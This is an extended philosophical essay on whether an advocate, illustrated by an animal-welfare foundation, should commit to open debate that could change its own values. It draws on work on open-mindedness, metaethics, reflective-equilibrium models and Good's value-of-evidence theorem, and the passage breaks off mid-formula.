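# Committing to deliberation that may change one's own values

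## What an advocate commits to by deliberating openly

Most people who hold moral or political values would like others to share them, and so would most churches, parties, charities and governments. They can promote their values through law, money, schooling, example or argument. Argument is unusual among these because advocates who give reasons invite reasons in return, and some of those may be good enough to change the advocates' own values.

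Philosophers have mostly studied parts of this problem separately. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask when open-mindedness is a virtue. Moral philosophers ask what moves people to do what they judge right, and whether there are facts that a value could get wrong. Anyone deciding whether to enter the argument needs to consider these questions together.

An advocate is an actor (a person, movement, institution or state) that tries to spread values it believes are correct but might be mistaken about. Open deliberation is an exchange of reasons in which each party is willing to revise its views, including its values, in response to what it hears. A value change is any change in what an actor cares about for its own sake, whatever the cause and whether for better or worse.

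Suppose, then, that a foundation spends almost everything it has on reducing animal suffering. Its directors are 80% confident that their ranking of values is right. They are considering a year of open debate with their ablest critics, and the result would bind the budget: if the critics prevail, the money goes elsewhere. (The animals have more riding on this than anyone, and will not be attending.)

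### The argument in premises

The reason for taking such a risk fits into three lines:

1. The advocate might be mistaken about some of its values.
2. Open deliberation corrects mistakes only if arguments can move the people who take part in it.
3. Therefore an advocate who relies on open deliberation to correct mistakes must accept that arguments may move the advocate as well.

This argument does not show that the advocate ought to deliberate, because someone open to changing their values can change them for the worse, and the foundation would have to estimate how likely each direction of change is. The premises also do not settle what makes a value mistaken, a question on which people who believe in moral facts disagree with those who do not.

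The first premise is modest. Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, points out that even someone whose basic moral beliefs are true can find good grounds for doubting them: a counter-argument, an implication she had not foreseen, disagreement from people she respects, a suspicion about how she acquired the belief, or the years since she last thought about it. A critic might reject the premise by saying "I know I am right", and Fantl (2024) offers some support for this reply. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* holds that a person can know a controversial claim to be true even when she finds every step of a counter-argument compelling and can't see a flaw. She then also knows that the argument is misleading, and so should not let it shift her confidence. Fantl thinks such knowledge extends to some moral matters, since people can know that certain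 acts are horribly wrong without training in ethics. He admits that his principle helps only those who do know, and he has no test for telling them from those who merely think they do. The foundation's directors can't use this reply, because although they may well know that cruelty to animals is wrong, they are 80% confident, and do not claim to know, that preventing it outranks everything else they could spend money on.

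The second premise is false as it stands. Fantl observes in his 2018 book (quoted in McCormick 2024, *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*) that a society can get the benefits of debate even if the advocates on both sides are closed-minded. In a trial, for example, neither barrister needs to be persuadable as long as the jury is. But if the directors misjudge what matters most, persuading the audience won't change the budget; the directors themselves have to be persuadable. So the premise should be that deliberation corrects a mistake only if arguments can move the people who hold it, and the conclusion still follows from that version.

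Dutilh Novaes (2023) raises a different doubt, about whether arguments move people much at all. Research on polarisation suggests to her that people who meet arguments against their views often become more convinced of their original views, and she notes that many arguments look like games in which the players want to score points. If so, the advocate risks little and gains little. Some of the evidence fits the foundation's case badly, though. Dutilh Novaes cites Cass Sunstein's work on polarisation, but Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, cites the same work and describes the effect as occurring within like-minded groups, whereas the foundation's case involves a year with one's ablest critics. And where people resist good counter-arguments out of confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes), they have a reason to work at being open. *Open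 mindedness as a corrective virtue* defends the trait on this ground.

The remaining case is an advocate who wants everyone else to be open to changing their values but won't change its own. Strictly speaking, the conclusion does not apply to this advocate, because the advocate keeps its mistakes rather than relying on deliberation to correct them. McCormick defends a similar position. Her example is a good friend who has lost a job, spent months stuck at home on social media and come to believe in QAnon, a conspiracy theory. She would listen hard and try to understand, hoping to change the friend's mind with no thought of changing her own.

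Fantl replies that such a person must either hide her closed mind or admit it. If she hides it, she deceives her friend, because she keeps quiet to stop him from rationally taking her less seriously. If she admits it, he stops listening. McCormick answers that reticence is not deceit where the friend could come to share the aim, which she describes as regaining autonomy. Fantl grants that people can sometimes avoid this dilemma if they have charm or an old friendship to draw on. A foundation debating able critics in public can count on neither, and one of them will surely soon ask what would change its budget.

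### Hearing, doubting and acting

The weakest promise an advocate can make is to hear the arguments. A stronger one is to lower its confidence when they seem good, and the strongest is to act on the values it ends up with.

Johnson, in *The Principle of Vulnerability*, asks arguers not to immunise their arguments from criticism, and an advocate could follow that rule with no intention of changing her mind. Casey explains why that intention may not count for much. People have no direct control over their beliefs. Someone who stands to win an ice cream by believing that 5 + 4 = 11 can say that she believes it, but she cannot make herself believe it. People do control the evidence they expose themselves to, so agreeing to hear a case means letting someone else influence beliefs that one cannot preserve by will. Casey compares this to chess, where a player consents to the game and then loses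 pieces against her will. The psychologist Carl Rogers thought much the same of merely understanding someone. In a passage that The Marginalian (2025) reprints, he warns that anyone who enters another person's private world without judging it runs "the risk of being changed". The drawbacks Casey lists of changing one's view are mundane. They are strained relations with those who keep the old view, other beliefs that no longer fit, embarrassment, and lost money and time. For the foundation, they would include some painful conversations with staff who joined to help animals.

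Promising to deliberate is still separate from promising to doubt. Fantl defines open-mindedness towards an argument as a willingness to lower one's confidence if, after spending some time with it, one finds every step compelling and cannot expose a flaw. Willingness to keep thinking is not enough, since a scholar might spend her life studying Zeno's arguments that nothing moves without ever expecting to find that nothing moves. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne suggested that a person could be open without having decided whether to lower their confidence. Fantl replies that if a man is asked whether he would rob a bank with the vault open and the guard unarmed, and he says "I'd have to see", he is willing to rob a bank. The Zeno scholar can safely listen for a lifetime because she is almost certain that things move. Directors at 80% confidence are not that certain, and if Casey is right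 about belief, a year of good arguments will probably lower their confidence whether or not they promised to let it.

Acting on the conclusions of deliberation is harder to promise, because people don't always do what they conclude they should. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will aim at what is good, gives the example of people who conclude that they ought to give to charity but don't. It also discusses whether someone buying a partner a birthday present would change his mind if he suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he would spend the money on something else. Most people would probably still buy the present.

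For this reason, critics also learn the most about the advocate from the strongest promise. Shields, in *On the value of changing your mind*, worries that people with other motives are skilled at faking a concern for truth. He argues that the best sign of real concern is changing one's mind in response to evidence when doing so will probably leave one worse off. He takes a commitment to be an intention plus a readiness to make sure it survives temptation. The foundation's budget clause supplies some of that readiness in advance. But it can also bind the directors too tightly. If outsiders judge the debate, the directors might finish the year unpersuaded and still owe the money to someone else's cause, and so act on values they did not come to hold.

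### Beliefs, vague values and basic values

Shields admires Diane Ravitch, a historian of education who argued for standardised testing and privatisation, served in the first Bush administration, and turned against the policies after seeing their results. Her values may not have changed at all, since she may have wanted well-taught children all along and learned that testing did not produce them. What an advocate stands to lose by deliberating depends a good deal on whether it might change their values or only their beliefs about how to achieve them.

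Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, gives an example in which only a factual belief changes. Someone who likes chocolates wants a yellow box close by because she believes it contains some. When she finds it empty, she loses interest in the box but likes chocolates as much as before. A person can also clarify a vague value. Clara has always valued honesty, by which she meant not knowingly saying false things, but she later comes to think that deceiving people without saying anything false is also dishonest. Replacing a value is a larger change. Anna used to eat meat, but she changes her values about the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian.

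Whether Anna has replaced a basic value depends on whether her belief about animals rests on a deeper principle. Aboodi (2016), in *One Thought Too Few*, calls a moral belief underived if its holder does not base it on some other normative principle. If Anna had always held that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, and had just learned that pigs suffer, she would be in the position of the woman with the yellow box. If she used to think that animals did not matter in themselves and now thinks that they do, and she bases neither view on a deeper principle, she has replaced one basic value with another. Aboodi borrows a clear case from the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a voter enters an argument as a libertarian and leaves it a social democrat. The voter changes sides because he has concluded that he wanted the wrong things, not because he has learned that the social democrats would better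 deliver what he wanted.

The line between clarifying and replacing values is less clear. Ammann counts Clara's change as a genuine value change because she could have developed her idea of honesty differently, for instance by becoming stricter or laxer about white lies. An advocate that agrees "only to clarify" its values has therefore agreed to a process that can also change them, perhaps without realizing it.

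The foundation could meet any of these during its year. Its critics might show that a campaign it pays for prevents no animal suffering, and the directors would then move the money to a better campaign. They might press the directors on whether a caged hen's frustrated urge to nest counts as suffering, or whether only pain does. Or they might persuade the directors that something else matters more than animal suffering. Forethought gives some reason to expect many changes of the first kind, since much apparent moral disagreement is disagreement about facts. For example, two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

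### Caring about whatever is best

Nearly any advocate should be glad to learn that its campaigns do not work, but whether it would be glad to lose a basic value depends on how it cares about the good. Forethought explains the difference using two terms from philosophy and the example of Alice, who helps the poor and believes that this is best. If she would keep helping the poor after learning that something else was best, she cares about the good de re ("of the thing itself"), meaning that she cares about a particular thing that she happens to think best. If she would change course, she cares about the good de dicto ("of what is said"), meaning that she wants whatever is in fact best.

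Suppose the foundation's directors care only about animals. If their critics persuade them, the animals will get no money, and by the directors' current values that is simply a loss, however good the arguments were. Directors who want whatever is best can see the same outcome as a possible gain. They should still fear losing a true value to a clever argument. But if animal suffering should not have come first, the debate will have corrected their priorities, as they wanted.

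Aboodi illustrates the point with a leader called Simona, who faces a decision next week that will affect many people. The right choice depends on whether equality is valuable in itself, as she has always thought. Her only time for hard thinking is tomorrow afternoon, if she sets it aside now. But she is more curious about whether states can own property on the moon. Wanting equality gives her no motive to ask whether equality matters, and simple curiosity about moral truth might well lead her to spend the afternoon on the moon question. A wish to choose rightly, whatever that turns out to require, would lead her to set the afternoon aside for thinking about equality.

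Smith regards this wish as a kind of fetish. He thinks good people care directly about justice, equality or the well-being of their fellows, and don't need a further desire to do what is right as such. Zhang (2021) extends the charge to anyone even partly moved by such a desire, while Bosco (2025) questions whether it supports Smith's conclusion about moral motivation. Aboodi's claim is easier to accept than the word "fetish" suggests, because the desires he counts as de dicto include a desire to do what best fits all of one's values, or what good deliberation would recommend. Even if the charge is correct, it concerns how admirable the motive is, and gives a person who cares only about equality no reason to question equality.

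Few advocates may care de dicto. Forethought suspects, without citing a survey, that most people today would find the idea confusing, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their more reflective self as alien. Others would accept reflection only within limits, much as politicians pick advisers to carry out their worldview, not to question it. Directors who think this way can still hold a year of debate and may learn a good deal about campaigns and hens, but by their own standards they would be foolish to let it bind the budget on anything beyond such factual questions.

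## Whether values can be mistaken, and what a change would correct

The foundation's directors are 80% confident that their ranking of values is right. If engineers are 80% confident that a bridge will hold, the other 20% is the chance that it falls. It is harder to say what the directors' other 20% is the chance of. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on how to reason about ethics without believing in moral facts, Lukas Gloor asks what it is "that we can get right or wrong." This is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. The directors need some answer to it, because a year of debate can correct their values only if those values can be mistaken.

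### Moral facts

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, the directors could be wrong about animals, just as people were once wrong about the age of the Earth, even if everyone on the board agreed. A correction is then a change that brings the directors' values closer to the facts. The critics' arguments are evidence about those facts, so directors who want whatever is best have a good reason to commit to following those arguments, as long as debate leads towards the truth more often than away from it.

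The directors may not like what they find. Forethought argues that if realism is true, the correct moral view will probably strike most people as very weird, because what morality requires is likely to differ widely from what they wanted to do anyway. This inference is open to doubt, since anyone who trusts debate to find moral facts has to assume that people already have some grasp of them, which should keep the truth from being completely foreign. But people can reach strange conclusions from a small initial grasp, just as mathematicians began with counting and arrived at infinities of different sizes. So the directors can't treat a strange conclusion as proof that the debate has gone wrong.

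Forethought also doubts that people would act on the moral truth even if they could learn it, for reasons that depend on how moral belief affects motivation. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong makes a person at least somewhat averse to it. If so, people may avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices, which could be why few enjoy a lecture on how much they should give to charity. Externalists think that a person can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal, so everyone might agree on the truth and still not change their behavior. The foundation's budget clause addresses the externalist worry because the money moves whether or not the directors are motivated to move it. But it makes the internalist worry worse, because directors who suspect where an argument is heading have more reason to avoid following it when the entire budget is at stake.

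### Present preferences

Simple subjectivists deny that there are any such facts. They hold that one outcome is better than another, relative to a given person, just when that person prefers it. People can still be wrong about the world, like the woman who wanted the empty chocolate box, and they can misjudge their own preferences. But on this view, if the directors really prefer to put animals first, they cannot be wrong to do so. A critic who persuades them to care more about something else doesn't correct a mistake, because each preference is right for as long as they hold it.

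Directors who care only about animals therefore still have reason to let the debate bind them only on factual questions. But those who want the money to follow the better argument would be right to let it bind them on values too, since simple subjectivism gives that preference the same standing as any other. They would then be acting on a value they already had rather than correcting a mistaken one.

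The trouble with this view is that people often don't have one clear set of present preferences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives several examples in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), an essay that both Forethought and Gloor draw on. Harriet has a sadistic wish to see her co-worker suffer, but wishes she didn't have it. Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, so she keeps paying to swap her tickets. Telling either of them to do what she now prefers doesn't help much. A board can have circular preferences like Francene's even if each member's preferences are consistent, because majority votes on pairs of options may not produce a ranking.

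### Idealised preferences

Idealising subjectivists try to explain such errors without appealing to moral facts. They hold that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some improving process, such as learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly or shedding her biases. The values she would then hold are her idealised values. A realist might also want to know what a wiser version of herself would think, but she would treat that opinion as evidence of what is valuable, whereas idealising subjectivists think the opinion makes the thing valuable.

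Carlsmith gives the example of Cindy, who tries to raise people's average well-being. If she knew more about what this implies, she would try to raise total well-being instead. The idealiser can say that Cindy's present value is mistaken and that switching would correct it. Gloor, who does not believe in moral facts, sees his own past changes of mind in roughly this way. They do not seem random to him, because he was trying to stay open to logical arguments and to appeals that fitted his most stable intuitions.

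He also describes how the improving process might go. A person moves into a comfortable house on a lake in a forest, with unlimited time and an AI adviser that knows the schools of philosophy and tries not to push any of them. She can hold simulated conversations with historical figures, or run a copy of her younger self who reads the philosopher Peter Singer earlier than she did, and see what the copy comes to believe. When she is ready, she writes down her values. A year of argument with able critics is a short part of the same process and takes few resources. If it is representative of the whole, the directors have reason to commit to its results.

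Gloor calls this policy deferring to reflection: giving the expected outcome of further reflection authority over one's present opinion about what to value. The policy is attractive because it seems to suit people who are unsure about metaethics. If there are moral facts, a person's idealised values are her best hope of matching them, and if even those values don't match, she could not have succeeded anyway. If there are no moral facts, she can still learn something about herself from her idealised values.

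### Carlsmith's case against the ideal self

Idealising subjectivism was once Carlsmith's best guess about metaethics. He came to think that an idealised self cannot have the authority realists give to moral facts. His reasons concern circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

The circularity appears when one asks which process counts as ideal. A blow to the head can change what someone values, but nobody wants to defer to the result. A realist can pick whichever process is best at finding the truth, but for the idealiser there is no truth until the process has produced it. If she picks the process using her present opinions, those opinions escape the scrutiny her others face. If she leaves the choice to her idealised self, she must already know which process produces that self, like a group that tries to settle a dispute over voting systems by voting under the best one. It also isn't enough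 for the idealised self to approve of the process that made it. Carlsmith points out that if he could brainwash someone into caring only about paperclips, he could probably also make the victim look back on the episode as "seeing the light".

Choosing a process does not remove the indeterminacy, since the result may still depend on accidents along the way. Carlsmith imagines a man who meets Suzy, a fan of the Stoics and of cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and befriends libertarians. If he had met someone else, he would now have different values, and more information might not lead the two versions of him to agree. Most idealisers agree with David Hume that facts about the world cannot settle what to want for its own sake, which implies that even knowing every fact would not be enough.

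Carlsmith uses "passivity" to mean the habit of treating every choice as an attempt to match a standard found somewhere else. He imagines someone who believes that the good is whatever she would think good if she had full information. She then gets full information and asks herself whether pleasure is good. On her view, the answer depends on whether she now thinks it is good, but to decide what she thinks, she asks whether it is good. She can repeat this reasoning forever, because she is looking elsewhere for an answer that only she can give.

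Carlsmith concludes that people cannot spend their lives trying to approximate their idealised selves. In a line Gloor quotes, he writes that "you must actively create yourself". One of Carlsmith's friends was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self, because what someone would value after reflection is one more fact about the world, and the person still has to decide how to respond to it. Hypothetical selves can offer advice, but the person chooses whether to defer to any of them.

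These objections count against treating the ideal self as the final standard of value, but much less against the practice of reflecting. Carlsmith himself says that the regress of processes checking other processes does not stop a person from finding one she would trust more than her present self. He also expects his possible selves to agree on a lot, since none of the remotely plausible ones wants to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. This suggests a more modest account of error, in which a person's value is mistaken if nearly every way of reflecting that she could reasonably accept would lead her to give it up. If those ways of reflecting would lead her to different conclusions, whether to keep the value is a choice rather than a matter of correcting an error.

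A later essay by Carlsmith, on what kind of philosophy AI systems should learn to do, helps explain why someone might trust a way of reflecting without thinking it objectively correct. He asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this case. People may still care which method is used to extend it, because one method is "ours". He adds that different people may have different methods. The foundation's critics could therefore reason without error by their own method and reach a conclusion that the directors' method would never have produced.

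### Discovered or chosen

Gloor approaches the same difficulty by asking whether people discover their idealised values or choose them. A person can discover hers if she would reach the same conclusions every time she deliberated. If her conclusions would vary, or if she would finish undecided, she has to choose some of her values.

Gloor thinks the truth lies in between, but that people tend to underrate the role of choice. Someone in the house on the lake has to decide whether to bring friends, who may sway her, or go alone and get lonely. She also has to decide whether to enhance her own mind and then trust the enhanced version. The outside world is on pause, so the animals' situation would feel less pressing, and she would lack the urgency that leads many people to devote themselves to a cause. Gloor asks why, if she can make these decisions before reflecting, she couldn't also decide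 some moral questions then. He expects many people would feel just as unsure inside the process as they did outside it.

Someone whose reflection does not lead to one answer has what Gloor calls under-defined values. Even complete knowledge of her beliefs and psychology would not identify a unique set of values as hers. This is a matter of degree and not always a problem, since it may not affect anything she does and she may not mind. Gloor objects only when people end up with such values by accident, for example because they wrongly believed in moral facts and were waiting for the answer to become clear.

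He compares ethics to athletic fitness. People who set out to become as fit as possible will eventually learn that marathon runners and sprinters are fit in different ways, and that no further research will show which is really fit. Some will not care which way they train. Others will find that they want to run marathons, and can train hard for them without thinking that sprinters are mistaken. He believes that "doing good impartially" is like this, and that people can reasonably spell it out in several ways.

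If he is right, the directors' 20% mixes two kinds of question. When a reader was reluctant to settle any moral question while so confused about consciousness, Gloor agreed that consciousness is a good topic to leave open, because later insights could change how everyone thinks about it. But he thought the question of how far to live for others and how far for oneself is urgent, and that its difficulty has little to do with missing science or undiscovered arguments. Similarly, the directors might learn something from their critics about what a caged hen feels. They are less likely to discover how much a hen's pain should count against a child's schooling, and may have to decide.

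### Whether others would end up in the same place

Many advocates hope not only to correct their own errors but also that everyone will come to agree if everyone reflects honestly. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that they will, starting with why people agree now. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a vaccination campaign. But if each had the power to design an ideal life, they would design very different ones. The first might choose endless undifferentiated bliss, with hardly a preference left in it.

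People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares it to an at least partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together whichever way they went, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will put them far apart. How far apart they end up depends on how random the walk is. If every step were random, the typical gap would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would put them ten times as far apart. If something also pulled them both towards the same point, the gap would stop growing.

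A moral realist can say that people who reflect will come to agree because they are discovering the same moral truth. Forethought thinks that without moral facts, nothing would be strong enough to bring them to agreement, because ethics has too many free parameters, meaning questions that people's shared starting points leave open. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it and what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. Reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simple principles and how far one is willing to move from one's starting point.

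Philosophers have tested part of this with computer models of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's judgements about cases and one's general principles to each other until they fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model in which a simulated person's position gets a score. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used it with these weights:

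Z = 0.55·A + 0.35·S + 0.10·F

A measures how well the person's theory accounts for her judgements, S measures how much the theory covers with few principles, and F measures how close she has stayed to her initial judgements. In one of Freivogel's examples, she starts with three judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will kill five, and a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone fits the first two judgements and contradicts the third. With these weights, she adopts the principle and gives up the third judgement.

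Whether that is a correction depends on the weights. Someone who cared more about staying faithful to her first judgements might keep all three and look for a subtler principle. Freivogel chose his weights because they worked well for bringing the simulated people to a full equilibrium. That is a sensible reason for a modeller, but it gives a bystander no reason to use the same weights. He then ran the model on pairs of starting points in 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments. The process increased agreement but did not always lead to a unique result, and he concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several positions, but not every position.

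*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports a gloomier result from a different model, in which people meet new cases one at a time. In its example, Tweedledum and Tweedledee start with the same views and then meet a case where principle and intuition conflict, such as an argument that eugenics would maximise well-being. One ignores the intuition and the other changes the principle. Both have followed the method correctly, yet their views may then diverge. In the simulations everyone reached an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on a small number of them, even when its members started with a great deal in common.

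The simulated people in both studies think alone, however, while the foundation's directors would be arguing with their critics. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that much of the agreement in real communities comes from contact between members, but contact can produce agreement without correcting anyone. Forethought notes that the Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president received a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. They may well be right, but the timing of the revelation gives little reason to think that argument changed the church's position.

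Forethought also sets a very high standard for convergence. It asks whether people would agree closely enough to create a future nearly as good as possible, even though a small disagreement about which experiences are best could lose most of the value. The foundation only has to decide how to spend one budget, and people who would build quite different utopias can agree that some farming practices should end.

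### What is left of the reason to commit

Reflection can fail to converge in two ways, a distinction Freivogel takes from the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. Different people may reach different conclusions, or one person may reach different conclusions depending on how her reflection happens to go.

If reflection would lead different people to different values, but each person to only one set, an idealising subjectivist still has a reason to deliberate. Her errors are errors by her own idealised values, so she can correct them even if her critics reach different values. But she can no longer expect open debate to win everyone over eventually, which is a serious loss for a movement that chose debate for that purpose. She should also be more careful about which arguments move her, since a critic with different idealised values may be leading her towards his. The damage is greater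 on questions where her own reflection could go several ways, because debate would determine which of several values she adopts when she could equally well have held any of them, and she might prefer to choose for herself.

Gloor thinks that if a form of moral realism with practical consequences is true, careful reasoners would agree after ideal reflection. If they wouldn't, this kind of realism is false, and the directors can no longer hope that debate will bring them closer to moral facts.

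Forethought argues that people should nevertheless act mostly as if broad convergence were true, because they can achieve more if it is. Suppose that nobody's values converge, and that someone who holds a billionth of the world's power spends her life increasing her share a hundredfold. Forethought estimates that, by her own values, she improves the future by about a millionth of what she could achieve with all the power. Now suppose that values do converge, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of the value it could. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand is then worth a millionth of the best possible future, and Forethought thinks that a dedicated person can do better than that. This is a reason to prefer shared projects to grabbing power. It supports staking the foundation's budget on a debate only if the debate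 is a good way to find the values on which people would converge.

Gloor's reply to a similar argument is that some people have more to lose than others. He compares moral views to mountains. Someone who sees several and feels drawn to none loses nothing by reflecting further in case there is really only one. Someone who has already found her mountain would have to give it up, and if there really are several, that is a real loss. She values her own moral view for the same kind of reason she would value the one true view if it existed, so the true view does not automatically outweigh hers. How much she should defer depends on how much of the landscape she cannot yet see and how attached she is to what she can. The foundation's directors are strongly attached to one moral view and admit they may be missing something, so they have a reason to commit to deliberation, but a weaker one than a new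 foundation with money and no cause would have.

Even a director who trusted her idealised self completely might not be able to follow its advice. Many people would not want to, as with the birthday present, and Forethought adds that many would not understand the reasons. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade her in an afternoon, unless she already strongly wants to defer. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The foundation's critics will have a year, and they share far more background knowledge with the directors. But if the directors are still unpersuaded after that year, their ranking may be right by their own idealised values, or the argument against it may take longer than a year to understand.

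## Estimating whether deliberation will improve one's values

The foundation's directors have to accept or refuse the year of debate before they know how it will go. The debate might correct their ranking of values if it is wrong, by replacing a mistaken value with a better one, or corrupt the ranking if it is right, by replacing a value with a worse one. Whether they should take the risk depends on how likely each outcome is and how much it would matter.

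### A model with three numbers

The following model is this reference's own. Let p be the chance that the directors' present values are right, c the chance that deliberation corrects them if they are wrong, and k the chance that it corrupts them if they are right. The overall chance of a correction is then (1 − p)c, and the overall chance of corruption is pk. If a correction would do as much good as a corruption would do harm, the directors should commit when

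(1 − p)c > pk

The directors put p at 0.8. They have no measurements of c or k for a debate like theirs, so this example assumes that c is 0.3 and k is 0.05. The chance of a correction is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the chance of corruption is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The debate therefore raises the chance that their values are right from 80% to 82%, and has only a 10% chance of changing their values at all. If their values have changed by the end of the year, there is a 60% chance that the change was a correction and a 40% chance that they were right before.

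A small error in estimating k could reverse this result. Gain and loss are equal at k = 0.075, and few people could tell a 5% chance of losing a true value from a 7.5% chance. The directors need k to be low because they are more likely to have a right value to lose than a wrong one to correct. At 80% confidence, deliberation has to be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong value as to corrupt a right one, and at 95% confidence, more than nineteen times as likely. That makes sense for people whose confidence is accurate, but overconfident advocates, who need correction most, will use the same calculation to decide against deliberating.

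The stakes may also be unequal. If G is the good that a correction would do and L is the harm that a corruption would do, the directors should commit when (1 − p)cG > pkL. With the numbers above, they should commit if L is less than one and a half times G. If the foundation pays for most of the world's work on fish welfare, and its critics want the money for schools, which have many other donors, L might be twice G. The expected loss would then be 0.08 against an expected gain of 0.06, in units of G, and the directors should decline. If the critics were instead pointing to some enormous problem that nobody funds, the difference in stakes would be a reason to agree to the debate.

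The model leaves out that values can change by degrees and that people can swap one mistaken value for another. It also leaves out the time and money a year of debate takes, and the possibility that the debate will improve the foundation's campaigns or the audience's values even if the directors keep their own. Finally, it treats present values as either right or wrong. Where the directors' values are under-defined, in Gloor's sense, a change may be neither a correction nor a corruption.

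In practice, the directors also could not work out c and k just from a record of how often past debates changed a board's values. They would need to know something about how values change as well. Suppose they learned that one in ten boards like theirs had changed its values after a similar debate. That rate fits both c = 0.3 with k = 0.05 and c = 0.1 with k = 0.1. In the second case, the chance of a correction is only 0.02 and the chance of corruption is 0.08, so four changes in five are for the worse. To tell the two cases apart, the directors would have to know which boards were right to begin with, and they are holding the debate because they can't be sure of that even about themselves.

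### Why free evidence helps

Some ways of changing one's mind can be expected not to make one's decisions worse. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of a decision, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the proof in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds that Hosiasson also anticipated it in a 1931 paper.

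Suppose the directors can fund a campaign for hens or a campaign for fish. The fish campaign is worth 7. The hen campaign is worth 10 if food companies keep their promises and 2 if they don't, and the directors think these equally likely, so its expected value is 6. If they choose now, they fund the fish campaign and get 7. If they can first find out for free whether the companies will keep their promises, they have an even chance of funding the hen campaign and getting 10 or funding the fish campaign and getting 7, which gives an expected value of 8.5. Schwarz gives the general reason in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Someone who learns first can expect the average of the maxima, which is never less than the maximum of the averages, the most that someone who chooses now can expect.

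The proof requires the person to update her beliefs by conditionalisation, which means that when she learns a fact, she adopts the probabilities she had already assigned on the supposition that it is true. She must then choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Learning must not use up anything she values, and it must not affect what her options are worth or how likely the relevant states of the world are. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) adds some technical requirements on her initial probabilities. She doesn't have to learn anything for certain, because *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence. That helps the directors, since debates seldom establish anything beyond doubt.

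Schwarz shows how easily the other conditions fail. Someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense is better off not learning who the villain is. In another of his cases, a psychologist has put a dollar into whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick without any evidence. Somebody then offers you a note that has a 90% chance of naming the right box. You can expect a dollar if you ignore the note, but only 90 cents if you read it, because you will then follow it. Other people's reactions can also make information harmful, a point that London and Mohseni credit to Hirshleifer. If the foundation's donors would leave on hearing that its budget was up for debate, holding the debate would cost the foundation their donations.

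The theorem also assumes that people know fairly exactly what they want. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. The theorem may therefore not apply to directors who can't say how to weigh a hen's pain against a child's schooling.

For a debate about values, the most important condition is that the person's basic desires stay the same, which Schwarz makes explicit in his own version of the proof. Suppose the directors care only about animals, and the experts who can tell them about the food companies will also try to convert them to funding schools. By the directors' present values, a grant to schools is worth 1. If there is a 20% chance that they will convert, they can expect 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 7 from hearing the experts, which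 is what they would get by funding the fish at once. If the chance is higher than 20%, hearing nobody is better by their present values.

The theorem is more reassuring for directors who want whatever is best. They can treat "animals should come first" as a claim that may be true or false, and the critics' arguments as evidence about it. If they conditionalise, they will give up their ranking only when the arguments have made the rival ranking more likely than their own. With two rankings and equal stakes, this guarantees that (1 − p)c is at least as great as pk. Even honest evidence sometimes misleads, so k isn't zero. But an advocate who is 95% confident and updates correctly has a lower k, because it takes stronger arguments to change her mind. The remaining danger for the directors is an influence that moves them further than its strength as evidence justifies.

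### Refining the values one has

London and Mohseni prove a theorem like Good's for people who are uncertain about their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange they have found, and at first each sees a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds, and the baker realises that he wants the rind for his pastries. They can then divide the orange by giving her the seeds and him the rind, which suits both of them better than half each.

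London and Mohseni call this kind of discovery refinement. Someone takes an act A and distinguishes two ways of doing it that she had not considered before, which between them cover every way of doing A. She doesn't know in advance how she will value them, but her expectations have to satisfy a condition called the Refinement Reflection Principle:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

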